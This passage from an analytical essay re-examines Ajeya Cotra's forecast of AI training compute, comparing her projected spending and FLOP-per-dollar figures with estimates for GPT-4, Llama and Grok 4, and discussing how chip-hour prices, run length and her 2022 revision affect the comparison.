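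Using 8-bit numbers doesn't guarantee the gain either. DeepSeek used them for much of V3's training and got about as many FLOP per chip-hour as Meta did with 16-bit numbers. But a comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* calls 8-bit numbers the likely mainstream format for pretraining and estimates that 200,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilisation. At $2 an hour, those chips would cost about $870 million, so the developer would get 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar, or 3.6 times the projection for the middle of 2026. This is close to a best case, because it assumes 8-bit numbers throughout and leaves no time for reinforcement learning.

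The gains from chips also come in steps, whereas the projection rises smoothly. A developer that kept using H100s at $2 an hour and 35 percent utilisation would have seen its price-performance ratio fall from 2.5 in the spring of 2024 to 1.9 by the middle of 2025, only because the projection rose. The ratio therefore depends partly on how recently the developer has bought new chips.

### The 2022 revision

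Cotra identified three of these four explanations. In her August 2022 update, she multiplied her 2020 figure by 2.5 for the A100, by 2.5 for the discounts that large companies get, and by 1.5 because utilisation had risen "maybe to ~50% or so", for a combined factor of 9.4. Hadshar applies the same change to 2025, raising that year's figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

The revised figure looks too high. It is three times what xAI got per dollar on the most favourable estimate for Grok 4, and five times what Meta would have got at its rate of computation and a price of $2 an hour in 2025. The original figure was too low by a factor of 3.2 for Grok 4 and 1.9 for Llama. The revision was therefore about as accurate as the original for Grok 4 and much less accurate for Llama, even though each of Cotra's three reasons for it was sensible.

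Cotra's revised price-performance trend was already too high when she published it in August 2022. It implies 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for that month, which would put the cost of GPT-4 at about $12 million. Even the amortised estimate of GPT-4's cost, the lowest available, is $34 million in 2020 dollars.

The revision implies too low an hourly price for chips. At 50 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, an H100 would have had to rent for 58 cents an hour in 2025 to deliver 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar. With 8-bit numbers, the price could have been $1.16. Both are below what a new H100 in Colossus lost in value each hour, even at the low purchase price of $35,000. Large customers did get discounts, but Cotra applied her discount to the price of an old chip and then added the full performance advantage of a new one, as if the new chip would rent for the same amount. She also assumed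 higher utilisation than the best-documented runs achieved.

Hadshar concluded nearly the opposite in 2023, writing that the revised forecast was already inaccurate but would "necessarily prove more accurate" than the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024. That makes sense only if the actual figure had already passed Cotra's. The disagreement probably comes from how price-performance was measured. The tournament question was about a processor's retail price at launch, and compute looks much cheaper if that price is spread over everything the chip could theoretically compute in its lifetime. An H100 offers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. Running at full speed for five years, it would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's revised figure. At 35 percent utilisation, it would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁸, excluding the cost of electricity.

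The superforecasters' figure was very close to what Meta got in 2024 for a training run at rental prices. This was mostly luck, because they were answering a different question and one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data.

### How a wrong price distorts the split

Nobody outside xAI knows what a chip-hour cost the company. If the true price was 50 percent above the estimate, xAI spent 50 percent more than estimated and got a third less computation per dollar. An error in the price therefore changes the spending and price-performance ratios by factors that cancel out, leaving the compute gap unchanged.

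| Price per H100-hour for Grok 4 | Spending | Price-performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| $1.99 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| $3.00 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| $3.85 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Underestimating the price of a chip-hour therefore produces both a low spending ratio and a high price-performance ratio, so the two are not independent findings. The forecast would then appear too high on spending and too low on price-performance, when it may have been nearly right about each.

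An error in the FLOP total changes compute and price-performance but not spending. An error in the number of chip-hours changes spending and price-performance, as an error in price does, if the FLOP total comes from somewhere else, such as the size of the model and its training data. But if the FLOP total was calculated from the chip-hours, as it was for GPT-4.5, the error changes spending and compute, and price-performance stays the same.

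Whether a dollar bought more compute than Cotra projected depends on the assumed price per chip-hour. For Llama, price-performance was above the projection at any price below about $5.10. Stanford HAI's $170 million estimate implies a price of $5.51, which is above that threshold but hard to believe for a company of Meta's size. For Grok 4, the threshold is about $6.30 using the headline figures, but only $2.80 if the run used 400 million chip-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A price of $2.80 is high for xAI but possible. The claim that a dollar bought more than projected is therefore fairly safe for 2024 and less safe for 2025.

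The split also depends on whether Cotra's $1 billion already includes a large-buyer discount. If it is a list-price figure, and a large company would have paid 2.5 times less, projected spending falls to $400 million and projected price-performance rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, with the same total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's spending ratio is then 0.99 and its price-performance ratio 1.27, so there is almost no shortfall in spending. Cotra's text allows this reading but doesn't require it.

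The two ratios may also be causally connected. A company that wants to train a model of a particular size can spend less if computation is cheap. It could also train a bigger model instead, and the growth in the largest runs suggests that companies did a good deal of this. But to the extent that companies had a target in FLOP, they spent less than projected because computation was cheaper, and the logarithmic split doesn't capture this effect.

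### Where the length of a run enters

Training for twice as long on the same machines doubles both the rental cost and the computation performed. FLOP per dollar stays the same, so when cost is measured by rental price, a longer run counts entirely as higher spending.

If "spending" means buying the machines, a longer training run improves price-performance but doesn't change spending. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate how much training a national project could do with a given hardware budget. They start from the H100's 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar and multiply by 100 days of running time, 40 percent utilisation and a factor of 2 for 8-bit numbers. Each dollar of hardware then buys 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 200-day run would get twice as much from the same dollar.

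GPT-4 shows how far the choice of measure can move the two ratios:

| Cost of GPT-4 | Spending | Price-performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | 0.27 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| Rental | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Purchase price of the machines | 5.4 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

If we use the purchase price, Cotra appears to have projected far too little spending and been far too optimistic about hardware. The other two rows suggest the reverse.

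### The comparison of growth rates

Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten compares growth rates, so its finding that Cotra was "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar as well as on spending does not necessarily contradict a price-performance ratio of 2 or 3. Alexander took the rates from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson had published that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Crox lists how much each input grows per year and multiplies the growth rates together. By Epoch AI's data, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

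Cotra's forecast of the price of computation got the growth rate about right, but most of its error was in the starting point and carried through to every later year. Her model has FLOP per dollar growing by a factor of 1.32 a year, and Berg and Ho use almost the same rate, 1.3, for the hardware alone. From GPT-4 to an H100 running at Llama's efficiency in mid-2025, FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35 a year in 2020 dollars. Using the headline figures for Grok 4 instead raises this to 1.6.

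Comparing growth rates avoids some errors that affect levels. If an outsider's hourly prices are always too low by the same factor, the levels of spending and price-performance are both wrong, but their growth rates are unaffected. Spending can also grow at similar rates under different definitions. Alexander describes willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres, which is many times the cost of renting them for one run.

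Spending is harder to reconcile because Cotra's growth rate changes in 2025. Alexander writes that she and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, with 30 percent a year coming from better algorithms, which make each FLOP more useful but not cheaper. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves physical computation growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. (He also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in physical computation, so the repeated number may be a slip.) On the line from $80 million to $1 billion, spending grows by a factor of 2.06 a year, and cheaper computation raises the growth in physical computation to a factor of 2.7. After 2025, the model's inputs give a factor of only 1.9.

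If the 2.8 figure is right, Alexander's verdict fits the years before 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, spending grew 1.9-fold a year and FLOP per dollar 1.6-fold, so computation grew about threefold a year, not far above the 2.7-fold growth on Cotra's line. The verdict would be too generous for the years after 2025. If computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year and the model's growth stayed at 1.9-fold, the gap would reach a factor of ten in about three and a half years. Even the difference between 3.6-fold and 2.8-fold yearly growth compounds to a factor of 3.5 over five years.

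Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of training runs. This objection applies to a calculation that treats spending as the purchase of machines, because the same machines do more work in a longer run. Cotra's input is instead the cost of the computation in one run, which already includes its length. For example, the 2.4-fold yearly growth in cost that Cottier and colleagues found includes a factor of 1.2 from longer runs. If FLOP per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, computation grew by 2.4 × 1.5, or 3.6-fold. Multiplying by 1.2 again would count the longer runs twice and give 4.3.

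In a reply to a reader, Crox agreed that data centres would very likely be more expensive than his scenarios assumed. But he noted that GPT-4.5's run had cost only about 5 percent of what OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. He thought his model's predictions hold up somewhat better if single runs take such a small share, though the model then can't show that companies could afford their total spending on computation.

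Some replies to Alexander's review questioned whether comparing inputs can explain why the forecast failed. One reader suggested that social pressure had largely settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had started with a better figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that she had little freedom because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. The reader pointed to her 2022 update, in which she shortened her forecast by changing several other inputs.

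The reader is right that the price of computation left Cotra a lot of freedom, since she could change the starting value almost tenfold using facts that were largely available in 2020. But that isn't evidence that she used this freedom to reach a comfortable answer. Her original figure was closer than her revised one to what Meta paid, and it was the revision that moved in the direction her social circle was moving.

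Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for inputs such as the halving time of computing prices. Alexander quotes this criticism with approval. Cotra's two single values for FLOP per dollar, 4 × 10¹⁷ and 3.8 × 10¹⁸, would have made a good range. Their geometric mean is 1.2 × 10¹⁸, almost exactly the headline figure for Grok 4, and Llama's rate in 2025 dollars and prices also falls between the two values.
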